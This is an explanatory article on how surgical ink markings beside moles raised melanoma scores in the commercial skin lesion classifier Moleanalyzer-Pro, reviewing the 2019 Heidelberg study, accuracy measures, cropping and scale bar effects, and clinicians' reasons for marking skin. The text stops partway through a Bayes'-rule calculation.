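# Surgical ink markings and melanoma scores in commercial skin lesion classifiers

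## What does a melanoma classifier do with a photograph?

A melanoma classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a skin lesion (any distinct spot or growth on the skin) and returns a score for how likely the lesion is to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Companies sell these programs to doctors to help them decide which lesions to remove. Dermatologists in Heidelberg tested one that was on sale in Europe and reported that it gave harmless moles much higher scores when violet surgical ink was visible beside them (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*).

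### Moles, melanomas and the dermatoscope

A nevus (plural nevi), or mole, is a benign growth of pigment cells. Melanoma is a cancer of the same cells. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, Rosic and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 325,000 people worldwide develop melanoma each year and 57,000 die of it, and cites a projection of 96,000 deaths a year by 2040. The outlook depends closely on how thick the tumour has grown, so a melanoma that a doctor overlooks may be much harder to treat by the time it is found.

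Mistaking a nevus for a melanoma does less harm in any one case than missing a melanoma, but there are far more nevi than melanomas. A doctor who cannot rule out melanoma removes or samples the lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue. If the lesion was a nevus, the patient is left with a wound and a scar. In *What is AI?*, an introduction for dermatologists, Du-Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020) also note the burden on health services that already have too much to do.

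Dermatologists try to reduce both errors with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light source that shows colours and structures the naked eye misses. Doctors who use one detect more skin cancers than doctors who rely on the naked eye. Most of the classifiers discussed here work from photographs taken through a dermatoscope, called dermoscopic images.

### Learning from labelled pictures

These classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn their own visual features from labelled pictures. A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers, and a CNN passes that grid through many layers of small filters. A filter in an early layer may respond to an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine such responses into more complex patterns. A filter responds to its feature wherever it appears in the image, a property that Du-Harpur and colleagues stress and that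 matters a good deal for ink.

Nobody writes diagnostic rules into the network. Developers collect images, attach a diagnosis to each as its label, and run a training procedure that repeats the same few steps many thousands of times. The network computes a score *p* between 0 and 1 for an image. The procedure compares *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion, and works out a penalty. A common choice is

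penalty = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The penalty is about 0.11 for a melanoma with a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for the same melanoma with a score of 0.1. Backpropagation then calculates how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the penalty, and the training procedure shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

The training penalty depends only on the score and the label, so it takes no account of the lesion's outline or of how the lesion differs from the surrounding skin. If something at the edge of the frame correlates with the diagnosis, the network can lower its penalty by using it, just as it can by using a tumour's pigment pattern. Developers can intervene, for instance by cropping every image to the lesion first, but ordinary training on whole images does not restrict the network to the lesion.

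The usual check on a trained network does not reliably expose the problem either. Developers hold back part of their image collection and measure accuracy on that part. The held-back images come from the same clinics and were photographed in the same ways as the training images, so a cue that worked in training tends to work again in the test. Outside images can give a different result. Du-Harpur and colleagues describe a skin lesion network for which one research group reported an AUC (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 0.91. When other researchers tried it on 100 lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public image archive (ISIC), it diagnosed 29 correctly, though that drop alone does not show which cues had failed.

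A label proxy is a visible feature of an image that predicts the label because of how people handled the case, not because of the disease. For example, if a clinic reserves its better camera for the lesions that worry its doctors, sharp photographs will be correlated with melanoma even though the disease doesn't affect sharpness.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, if a clinic photographed melanomas and benign lesions with different cameras, and one took sharper pictures, a network that relied on sharpness would do well there and badly in a clinic with a single camera. Surgical ink may also be a shortcut, since clinicians often mark the lesions they intend to remove.

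### Scores and thresholds on ten invented lesions

The network outputs a melanoma score, which is higher when the classifier rates melanoma as more likely. To classify a lesion as malignant or benign, someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as malignant. Winkler and colleagues used 0.5.

The table below lists ten invented lesions, four melanomas and six nevi, in order of score. The last column shows what would happen if a change in the photographs raised every score.

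| Lesion | Diagnosis | Melanoma score | Score after an upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | melanoma | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| B | melanoma | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| C | nevus | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| D | melanoma | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| E | nevus | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| F | melanoma | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| G | nevus | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| H | nevus | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| I | nevus | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| J | nevus | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier calls A, B, C and D malignant. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas called malignant. It is 75% here, or three of four, because the classifier misses F. Specificity is the share of benign lesions called benign. It is 83% here, or five of six, because C is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches F and raises sensitivity to 100%, but it also makes E a false alarm and lowers specificity to 67%.

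When a classifier's scores for melanomas and other lesions overlap, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on ordinary close-up photographs in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31 raised sensitivity from 60.5% to 69.7% and reduced specificity from 79.4% to 74.8%.

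Researchers judge a classifier apart from any one threshold by plotting its sensitivity against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a random melanoma scores higher than a random benign lesion, so it is easy to compute by hand for a small set. Four melanomas and six nevi form 24 pairs. Melanomas A and B each outscore all six nevi, D outscores five and F outscores four, so the melanoma scores higher in 21 pairs and the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

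With the scores in the last column and the same threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all four melanomas but also calls C, E and G malignant, and specificity falls from 83% to 50%. The AUC does not change because the order of the lesions is the same. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would restore the original verdict for every lesion.

That remedy works only if the shift affects every photograph. If E and G rise to 0.70 and 0.55 and the other eight lesions keep their first scores, specificity at 0.5 is again 50%. But these nevi now score higher than some of the melanomas, and the AUC falls to 19/24, or about 0.79. A clinic where only some lesions carry ink is closer to this second case.

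### The device in the 2019 study

Winkler and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier from FotoFinder Systems in Bad Birnbach, Germany. *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a modified version of Inception-v4, a CNN design from Google. A consortium of industry and academic partners developed the prototype through transfer learning, taking a network already trained to recognise images and training it further on dermoscopic images with their diagnoses. *Man against machine* (2018) reports an early test against 58 dermatologists.

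Winkler and colleagues report more than 120,000 training images. Vollmer and colleagues report 129,487, of which 100,021 showed benign lesions and 29,466 malignant ones, and a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis*, gives more than 150,000 for another study of the same product. The training set may have grown between versions. Even the smallest of these counts is far too large for anyone to have chosen each picture with stray cues in mind.

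The device performs well by the standards of the field. Haenssle and colleagues tested it on 100 varied lesions and found a sensitivity of 95.0%, a specificity of 76.7% and an AUC of 0.918. The 96 dermatologists in the same study, working from the dermoscopic image alone, averaged 89.0% sensitivity and 80.7% specificity in their management decisions. Vollmer and colleagues tested the device on 350 lesions and found a lower sensitivity of 88.2% and a lower specificity of 69.0%, with 17 of 77 nevi classified as malignant. Some false alarms on nevi are therefore normal for the device, and any effect of ink would add to them.

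Much of this evidence comes from people with ties to the product. Holger Haenssle helped develop the prototype, and both he and Julia Winkler have disclosed payments from FotoFinder. These ties justify some caution about the favourable accuracy figures, but they give little reason to doubt a finding that is unfavourable to the device.

In the user manual for version 6.1, FotoFinder (2024) describes the score as a measure of similarity to malignant lesions. The company states that the software does not diagnose disease, and lists a physician relying on the result alone as a foreseeable misuse. Scores of 0.50 or higher count as "conspicuous". By 2024 the comparison covered several skin cancers besides melanoma, but the 2019 study included only nevi and melanomas, so "melanoma score" is accurate for that study. FotoFinder also tells doctors not to use the score within 30 mm of markings on the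 skin, giving tattoos as an example.

Moleanalyzer-Pro draws an outline around the lesion and uses it to measure features such as area and asymmetry. According to FotoFinder's manual, this outline and the AI score are independent of each other, so the score does not depend on separating the lesion from the surrounding skin.

Winkler and colleagues call the device approved for the European market, but strictly speaking nobody approves medical devices in Europe, as VDE, a German technical association, explains to manufacturers. The manufacturer affixes the CE mark after showing that the product is safe and fulfils its medical purpose. For products above Class I, the lowest risk class, the product must also be certified by a notified body, an independent organisation that member states designate and monitor. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)542* (2012) describes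 much the same arrangement under the older directives, which still applied when Winkler and colleagues ran their tests in 2018.

Moleanalyzer-Pro's regulatory class has changed over time. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the health service in England, listed version 3.4 as Class I in its *Regulatory information*. It added that the British regulator thought Class IIa more fitting because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk to the patient. FotoFinder's *MDR-Certified & Reliable* now lists the company's software as Class IIa. If the version in the 2019 study was still in Class I, FotoFinder could sell it without outside certification. A CE mark in either class does not show that anyone had tested the program on inked skin.

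### Ink under magnification

Surgeons' skin-marking pens commonly contain gentian violet, a violet dye. Here, "skin marking" or "ink" means the dots, lines or circles that such a pen leaves near a lesion. In a dermoscopic image, the dye appears as a strong blue to violet against pink or tan skin. Magnification also makes the marking look large. A pen line one millimetre wide looks slight on a patient's back, but in a close-up of a five-millimetre mole it is a fifth as wide as the mole.

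The ink's colour is also relevant. Du-Harpur and colleagues give the blue-grey veil that can lie over part of a melanoma as an example of a feature that a filter might respond to. Ink could in principle raise a score because it resembles such a feature, or because marked lesions in the training images were more often melanomas, and the score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

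The software shrinks the photograph to 299 by 299 pixels before passing it to the network. The network receives any surgical ink along with the mole unless someone has cropped the ink out first.

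## What happened when the same moles were scored with and without ink?

Doctors often monitor a mole by photographing it again after some months and comparing the pictures. During routine follow-up of this kind, dermatologists in Heidelberg noticed that Moleanalyzer-Pro classified some unchanged moles as malignant when surgical ink was visible. This observation led to the Heidelberg experiment.

A few cases like that could not show that ink was the cause. Photographs taken months apart also differ in lighting and focus, and the patient may have been in the sun in between. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* describes a controlled test. The classifier scored each lesion with and without ink, so each lesion served as its own control.

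### Three versions of each lesion

The test set contained 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas). Winkler and colleagues prepared three pictures of each, 390 in all. The first showed the lesion on clean skin and the second with ink nearby. For the third, dermatologists cropped out the ink, leaving little besides the lesion.

The team photographed each nevus, drew on the skin near it with a gentian violet surgical pen, and photographed it again. They added digital ink to the melanoma photographs in Adobe Photoshop.

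This difference could have biased the comparison between the two groups if the classifier reacted differently to Photoshop marks than to real ink. The team therefore tried both kinds of ink on 20 nevi. The mean melanoma score was 0.15 on clean skin, 0.52 with real ink and 0.59 with digital ink. Digital ink looks like a fair substitute. It may raise scores slightly more than real ink, but with 20 nevi the gap of 0.07 may be chance. If the gap is real, the inked melanomas scored a little higher than they would have with a pen, which makes the classifier look slightly better at telling inked melanomas from inked nevi than it is. The false alarms on marked nevi are unaffected, since they all came from real ink.

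The 20 nevi also help with a second concern, that each inked picture was a new exposure, which can change the score by itself. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured this effect in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*. They took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions with a later version of the same product, repeating the exposure, turning the camera in steps of 90 degrees and switching between two magnifications. Between pictures of the same lesion, the score changed by an average of 0.102, up or down, and the verdict changed in 7.5% of cases.

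Those figures are too small to explain the ink result. Even if all of those changes had been increases, the mean score would have risen by only about 0.10, whereas the mean for the 107 nevi rose by 0.38 with ink. At a 7.5% rate of changed verdicts, about eight of the 107 nevi would change, some of them from malignant to benign. Digital ink, added in Photoshop, requires no second photograph, and it raised the scores of the 20 nevi at least as much as the pen did.

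The study's abstract describes the markings as "removed" in the third set of pictures. Dermatologists did this by cropping each photograph by hand to focus on the lesion, which also cut out whatever else lay near the edge of the frame. Nobody erased the ink and filled in the skin beneath, as "removed" might suggest.

### From 17 false alarms to 58

The table gives the results at the threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The counts follow from the published percentages.

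| | Clean skin | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the 107 nevi | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Nevi called malignant | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Specificity | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) |
| Melanomas caught, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% (79–99.2) | 100% (85.7–100) | 100% (85.7–100) |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Without ink, the classifier gave false positives for 17 nevi (16%). That rate is typical for this device, which classified 90% of nevi correctly when Haenssle and colleagues tested it and did somewhat worse in a later test on 350 lesions.

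With ink in the image, the classifier labeled 58 nevi malignant, more than half of the total, up from 17 without ink. It therefore changed its classification from benign to malignant for at least 41 of the 90 nevi it had judged correctly on clean skin, which is nearly half. The true number is higher if any nevus changed from malignant to benign. The fall in specificity was statistically significant (P < 0.001).

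Ink raised the false-positive rate from 15.9% to 54.2%, an increase of about 38 percentage points. Sutton (2019), in the August news report *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis, training*, misstated this as an increase to around 40%.

Sutton gives a confidence interval for the mean nevus score of 0.10 to 0.22 on clean skin and 0.46 to 0.62 with ink, so the two intervals do not overlap. The mean melanoma score rose from 0.94 (0.85 to 1.00) on clean skin to 1.00 (0.99 to 1.00) with ink. Ink raised the mean in both groups, but the melanoma scores could rise only slightly because they were already close to the maximum.

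### One nevus from 0.001 to 0.981

Ink could change a single lesion's score far more than it changed the average. One nevus scored 0.001 on clean skin, about the most benign score possible, and 0.981 with ink beside it. After a dermatologist cropped the picture, it scored 0.001 again.

Cropping out the surroundings of the nevus returned the score to 0.001, which suggests that something in them had raised it. If the score had risen because the pen reddened the nevus or because the second exposure was darker, it should have stayed high, since cropping would not have removed those changes.

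A score between 0 and 1 is also a poor ruler for measuring how hard the ink pushed. Haenssle and colleagues mention that the network's last step is a softmax layer, a standard formula that squeezes unlimited internal values into the range from 0 to 1. With two classes, the formula amounts to

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *z* is an internal value that can be any number, positive or negative. A score of 0.5 corresponds to *z* = 0. A score of 0.001 corresponds to *z* of about −6.9, and 0.981 to about +3.9, so ink moved this nevus by nearly 11 units.

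Suppose ink also raised a melanoma's *z* by 11 units. A melanoma scored at 0.94 has a *z* of about 2.8, so adding 11 would take it to nearly 14 and its score to 0.999999, a rise of only 0.06. The small rise in the melanoma scores is therefore no evidence that ink beside melanomas had no effect on the classifier, since an equally strong effect on *z* would also have raised those scores only slightly.

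### Why the AUC fell so little

When the moles were scored with ink, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so on its own it would make ink look like a minor problem. Even the lower AUC is better than many published classifiers achieve. *Man against machine* reported an AUC of 0.86 in an early test of the prototype, on a different set of 100 images.

The AUC is the share of melanoma-nevus pairs in which the melanoma has the higher score. The 23 melanomas and 107 nevi form 2,461 such pairs. The nevus scored higher in about 76 pairs on clean skin, about 192 with ink, and about 17 after cropping. On average, then, about eight inked nevi scored higher than each inked melanoma.

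Fifty-eight inked nevi scored above the threshold, making them false alarms. All 23 inked melanomas also scored above it, so any nevus that outscored a melanoma must be among those 58. This implies that the average melanoma still outscored about 50 of the 58 false alarms. For example, a nevus whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.85 becomes a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't lower the AUC if the melanomas all score 0.99.

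The AUC is also the average specificity, or share of nevi scoring below the threshold, when the threshold is set at the score of each of the 23 melanomas in turn. For the inked pictures this average is 92.2%, compared with a specificity of 45.8% at the threshold of 0.5. Good thresholds for the inked pictures therefore existed, but they were far above 0.5.

A threshold close to the inked melanomas' scores would be awkward to use. Their mean score rounded to 1.00, so the threshold would lie in the last few hundredths of the scale, and a doctor would have to treat 0.97 as reassuring and 0.995 as alarming. The same threshold would also miss melanomas on clean skin, where they score somewhat lower.

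The AUC of 0.922 also comes from a test in which every lesion had ink, whereas in a clinic only some do. There, an inked nevus may be compared with an unmarked melanoma, whose score has not been raised by ink as the melanoma scores were in the experiment. How far the AUC would fall depends on which lesions the doctors mark, but 0.922 is probably too high for a mixture in which the nevi have ink and the melanomas do not.

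After cropping, a nevus scored above a melanoma in only 17 pairs, or fewer than one nevus per melanoma on average, which is an almost perfect ranking. Cropping therefore lowered all the scores and also separated the melanomas from the nevi better than the pictures of unmarked skin had.

### What the heat maps add

Adding ink raised the moles' melanoma scores. Winkler and colleagues made heat maps, which colour each area of an image by its influence on the network's score.

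Their method was the simplest of its kind, which they call vanilla gradient descent backpropagation. It uses the same backpropagation as training, but the network's internal numbers stay fixed and the calculation runs on to the picture itself. It works out how much the score *s* would change if pixel *i*, with brightness *x*ᵢ, became very slightly brighter or darker:

heat at pixel *i* = |∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

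Pixels with large values appear hot on the heatmaps. If a network judged a nevus by its pigment, the hot pixels should cluster on the nevus. In this study, the maps linked the increase in false alarms to the blue markings. This is consistent with the scores and makes an unnoticed difference between the photographs a less likely explanation.

Heat maps of this sort are weak evidence on their own. They measure how the score responds to a tiny change in one pixel, which can differ from how it would respond if the whole mark were removed. When the score is already close to 0 or 1, a small change in any pixel may hardly move it, even if that pixel helped make the score so extreme. This is because the slope of the score formula is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.019 at 0.981. This factor is the same for every pixel in a picture, so it does not distort the pattern within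 one map, but it does make raw heat hard to compare between maps. Programs that draw such maps commonly rescale each one to its own hottest pixel, so every map has hot areas whether or not anything in the picture affects the score much.

Some nevi scored the same with and without ink. For these lesions, the paired scores are a better guide to the ink's effect than any heatmap. The ink made no practical difference to their classification, whichever pixels the heatmap highlights.

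There are at least two possible reasons why ink changed some scores much more than others. The marks may have differed, since a faint dot far from the nevus gives the network less to respond to than a thick line close by. Or the network may have responded to the ink in every picture, but the response didn't always show in the score. For example, suppose ink adds 6 units to *z* for two hypothetical nevi. The first goes from −3 to +3, which raises its score from 0.05 to 0.95. The second goes from −12 to −6, which raises its score from practically zero to 0.002. Someone looking only at the scores would conclude that ink affected just the first nevus, although *z* rose by the same amount in both.

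The maps also don't show why the network responds to ink. They would highlight the same pixels whether the cause was the training images, as Winkler and colleagues suspect, or the colour of the dye.

### Why cropped pictures did better than clean ones

After cropping, the classifier had three false alarms, compared with 17 on clean skin, and the mean nevus score was 0.03, compared with 0.16. If ink were the only problem, cropping should have brought the results back to those on clean skin. Instead, at least 14 nevi that the classifier called malignant on clean skin were called benign when most of the skin around them was cropped out.

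In the cropped pictures, the score of the one melanoma that the classifier had missed on clean skin rose from below the threshold to above it. Something about these pictures led the classifier to score nevi lower and at least one melanoma higher.

One possible reason is that dermoscopic photographs without ink still often contain hairs, gel bubbles, rulers or dark corners where the round lens cuts off the light. If some of these falsely raise the classifier's melanoma score, a tight crop removes them too.

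Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) found good evidence that this product could react to such things. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, they repeated the experiment with scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscopes print into the picture. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. Some of the bars harmed the classifier's performance more than ink ever did. Specificity was 87.9% without a scale bar, but four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every nevus malignant. Two of the bars also made the classifier worse at ranking melanomas above nevi, and the worse of them reduced the AUC to 0.520, barely better than guessing.

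Dark corners had a similar effect on some research classifiers. For *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021), Maron, Hekler and colleagues trained networks of a common design on one public image collection and tested them on pictures from a Portuguese hospital, most of which had black corners. The networks called 30.9% of the nevi benign. When the researchers cropped the pictures just enough to remove the corners, that share rose to 65.8%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.5%.

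A second possible reason is that cropping enlarges the nevus in the 299-by-299-pixel version that the network receives. A nevus that fills 40% of the photograph's width is about 120 pixels across in that version. If the photograph is cropped so that the nevus fills 80% of the width, the nevus is about 239 pixels across and covers four times as many pixels, so the network receives finer detail of the pigment pattern. Maron and colleagues raise the same problem with their own result, noting that a better score after cropping does not prove that the discarded background had worsened the score, because cropping changes the resolution as well as the content.

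The 2019 experiment cannot separate the two reasons, because every crop did both things. A researcher could separate them by cropping the clean-skin photographs to several widths, or by pasting the cropped lesion back into plain skin at its original size. The comparison between ink and clean skin does not have this problem, since both pictures show the whole field of view.

Cropping helped in this test, but it can make other networks miss far more melanomas. Maron and colleagues ran the same test on networks they had trained on a different collection of images, from the ISIC archive. Removing the black corners raised these networks' specificity slightly, from 85.4% to 89.4%, but lowered their sensitivity from 82% to 67.5%.

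They also found that the exact cut can matter. In a related experiment, they blanked out everything except the lesion, using outlines drawn either by a program or by an expert dermatologist. For the networks trained on ISIC images, switching from the program's outlines to the expert's lowered specificity from 82.4% to 63.2%, possibly because these networks had learned from images with program-drawn outlines. The dermatologists in the Heidelberg study also cropped by hand, and another group might crop closer to the lesion, or less closely, and get a figure other than 97.2%.

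*The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation on the Performance of Dermatoscopic Image Classification* (2020) compared several ways of using lesion outlines, including cropping, and found that none significantly improved the recognition of melanoma. Cropping did help with seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth, but removing the whole background made the overall results significantly worse. Some of the surrounding skin may be useful to a classifier, as it is to a dermatologist. Maron and colleagues point out that sun damage and extra blood vessels around a lesion are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer.

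So the rise from 84.1% to 97.2% is a finding about this device and these 107 nevi. It is less secure than the fall to 45.8%, which came from a cleaner comparison.

### Nevi without histology, and 23 obvious melanomas

The nevi were diagnosed by clinical judgement, and no pathologist had examined their tissue, so a few might have been early melanomas. That would matter a good deal in a study of accuracy, but it matters little here because a lesion's label was the same in all three sets of pictures. A wrong label could not explain why the lesion's score rose when ink was added beside it and fell when the ink was cropped out.

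The missing histology also matters because nevi without it are mostly ones that did not worry a doctor enough to remove them. The nevi that carry surgical ink in daily practice are often ones a doctor has decided to remove. These look more like melanoma and probably score higher before any ink is added. Some would already be false positives, so ink could create fewer new ones. Others would score just below 0.5, where a small increase would be enough to make them false positives. The figure of 58 in 107 could therefore be too high or too low for these nevi.

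The study's evidence on melanomas is its weakest, because it included only 23. The rise in sensitivity from 95.7% to 100% came from a single lesion, so it doesn't show that ink helps the classifier find melanomas. Even with all 23 detected, the confidence interval includes a true sensitivity of about 86%.

The melanomas were also easy to classify. Their mean score on clean skin was 0.94, including the missed melanoma, which scored below 0.5, so the other 22 must have averaged at least about 0.95. Doctors most need help with early melanomas that resemble nevi and score in the middle of the scale. Ink might well push those over the threshold, but a device that catches them only after a doctor has marked them adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. The experiment had too few such melanomas to test this.

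All the patients had fair skin. The effect could be weaker or different on brown skin, because violet ink stands out less against it and the network may have seen fewer examples of it in training. The marks also came from one kind of pen, and a black or red marker or a printed sticker might do more harm or none.

The results come from one version of one product. Maron and colleagues caution that the ink finding may not apply to other networks, since a network's response to an artefact depends on the images it was trained on. A later version of the product, used in the scale bar study, was trained on more images than the version in the ink study. On pictures without scale bars, it caught 20 of 23 melanomas and raised 13 false alarms among 107 nevi, whereas the earlier version had caught 22 and raised 17. The two studies share a trial registration and the same numbers of nevi and melanomas,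 so the lesions may well be the same. If they are, the update changed several verdicts on pictures with nothing added to them. The update may also have changed the response to ink, though the scale bar results suggest that objects near a lesion could still mislead the newer version.

Holger Haenssle helped develop the prototype and was also on the team that tested it with ink. His ties to the product matter most for the pictures that dermatologists cropped by hand, where the device reached an AUC of 0.993. This is the study's most favorable result and the one that most needs to be repeated by a group with no connection to the company.

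## Why do clinicians draw on the skin, and what does a mark reveal?

In ordinary practice, doctors who mark the skin are usually planning an operation. The dermatologists in Heidelberg marked the skin beside those 107 nevi only to test the classifier.

### Planning the cut

Before removing a whole lesion for diagnosis, a doctor outlines it with a surgical marker, leaving a margin of normal-looking skin, and adds a small triangle at either side. StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, recommends an ellipse about three times as long as it is wide, so that the wound closes without bunched skin at the ends. The doctor draws the outline before injecting the local anaesthetic because the injection distorts the skin and can hide the lesion's edge.

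*Skin procedures in general practice*, an Australian guide, notes that a fine permanent marker can replace the traditional gentian violet pen and is less likely to run when the doctor washes the skin. Surgical ink in photographs therefore may not be violet. *Marking a surgical margin for excision* describes how to mark basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. The doctor wipes the skin with alcohol, stretches it, examines the lesion through a dermatoscope and then dots around its outer edge.

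The outline around a suspected melanoma may reveal how deep the doctor thinks the tumour goes, as well as the intention to cut. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* that a surgeon's margin can depend on the suspected depth. They prefer to remove a melanoma in situ, which is confined to the outermost layer of skin, with a margin wide enough to cure it in one operation. If they suspect an invasive melanoma, they may cut closer at first, because the patient will need a second, wider operation anyway. If a doctor with these habits draws the planned cut, the gap between ink and lesion will correlate with the suspected depth.

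### Finding a biopsy site again

Often one doctor biopsies a lesion and another removes the rest weeks or months later. By then the small wound may have healed and be hard to find, especially among old scars and other biopsy sites or on a part of the back that the patient cannot see.

Patients cannot always locate their own biopsy sites. In *Patients' recall of visible skin biopsy sites* (2008), 31.4% of 51 patients could not accurately identify where a doctor had taken the sample. Jamie McGinness, a dermatologic surgeon, and colleagues studied 271 biopsy sites in patients about to have Mohs surgery, in which the surgeon removes a skin cancer in stages and checks each piece of tissue under a microscope. The Hospitalist reported that patients misidentified 16.6% of the sites and physicians 5.9%, and that both were wrong about 4.4%. With photographs from before the operation, they identified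 every site correctly.

The Hospitalist reported similar figures for a later group of 329 patients, 12.5% for patients and 6.7% for the physician. Photographs prevented three wrong-site operations among the 239 patients who had photographs. The surgeon, Dr. Etzkorn, said he and the patient had both been confident of the wrong spot.

*How dermatologic surgeons decide to proceed with surgery for nonmelanoma skin cancer* (2024) gives a much lower figure. Surgeons at 22 American academic centres were initially unsure of the site in 98 of 17,076 cases (about 0.6%). This was more common when the biopsy was over 30 days old. They resolved the uncertainty in 80 of these cases and postponed surgery in the other 18. This does not contradict the earlier figures, because the 98 cases exclude any in which the surgeon was confident of the wrong site.

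Alam, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Multistep Approach to Improving Biopsy Site Identification in Dermatology*, sought agreement on how to prevent such mistakes through a Delphi process, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's answers and then answer again. Of the 45 surgeons who completed the first round, 82% supported circling or otherwise marking the site at the consultation before surgery, 93% supported photographing the marked site for the medical record, and 82% supported marking it again on the day of the operation. All three measures passed the study's 80% threshold for strong consensus, but the study did not test whether they reduce errors.

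The support for photographing the marked site helps explain how ink gets into medical pictures. Ink wears off, but a photograph of the circle can still guide a surgeon weeks later. Most such photographs are probably not dermoscopic, because a picture meant to locate a site has to show a landmark on the body, and only 20% of the surgeons favoured examining the site with a dermatoscope at the consultation. The survey therefore can't show how often ink appears in the close-ups that classifiers learn from.

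### The right lesion on the day

A mark also helps the surgeon operate on the right lesion. Wrong-site surgery is one of the serious errors that hospitals are expected to prevent. According to provisional figures in NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026), hospitals reported 166 cases between April 2025 and March 2026, including 22 removals or biopsies of the wrong skin lesion.

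*CORESS Feedback*, which publishes confidential reports from surgeons, describes a case of wrong-site skin surgery. A woman with a suspected basal cell carcinoma on her shoulder arrived for surgery and found that the consultant she had seen was on holiday. The replacement surgeon was running late and operated on an unmarked site, although staff had already ticked "marked" on the checklist to save time. The surgeon removed the wrong piece of skin, and the patient needed a second operation.

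The mark also has to survive washing. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, a review of the safety checks that American hospitals make before surgery, shows a forearm that three doctors marked in turn. The first wrote on a dressing, which came off. The second used an ordinary pen, and the ink washed off. The third used a permanent marker, and only that mark stayed. Ink that withstands surgical washing will still be there if someone photographs the lesion shortly before the operation.

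Some patients have so many moles that a description such as "mole on the upper back" doesn't identify a particular one. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* notes that people with atypical mole syndrome can have more than 300. It recommends photographing the suspicious ones, for instance with a mobile phone, so that the surgeon can find and mark them.

### From suspicion to label

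Suppose a doctor finds one of a patient's moles suspicious, marks it, photographs it and removes it. The photograph enters an image collection, labeled with the pathologist's diagnosis. The pathologist makes that diagnosis from the tissue, without using the ink. But the doctor marked the mole because it looked suspicious, and doctors' suspicions are right more often than chance, so across many patients the ink will correlate with the label. If the doctor photographs the mole before marking it, the picture shows the same mole without the ink.

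A mark made at this stage records the clinician's belief, which can be wrong. *Photographic Confirmation of Biopsy Sites Saves Lives* (Jueng, Desai and Kohli, 2021) describes a 36-year-old veteran with six biopsy sites. The sample from the right middle of the back was melanoma, and the one from lower down was not cancer. Five months later, at another hospital, a nurse practitioner circled and photographed the lower scar, believing it was the melanoma site. The surgeon noticed the mismatch on the day of the operation by comparing this photograph with the originals, and removed the correct scar.

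The nurse practitioner in that case already had the biopsy report. Ink drawn after a biopsy result can reflect the pathologist's diagnosis as well as a doctor's suspicion, which would make it an even better predictor of the label. But photographs taken at that stage are less useful for training a classifier, because the biopsy may have removed most of the lesion.

Other marks have nothing to do with suspicion. At routine follow-up, where the Heidelberg team first noticed the problem, a dermatologist may put a dot beside each of several stable moles to match them with last year's photographs. Alam and colleagues describe a technique in which the surgeon inks the spot where they think the biopsy was taken, asks the patient to touch where they think it was, and checks the patient's fingertip for ink. It may be impossible to tell from a close-up alone which kind of mark it shows.

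### The odds that a marked lesion is a melanoma

How strongly a mark predicts melanoma depends on how often each kind of lesion carries one. The calculation is easiest with odds, here the number of melanomas divided by the number of nevi. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(mark | melanoma) / P(mark | nevus).

The prior odds are the odds of melanoma before anyone looks for ink, and the posterior odds are the odds among marked lesions. P(mark | melanoma) is the share of melanomas that carry a mark, and P(mark | nevus) is the same share for nevi. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second.

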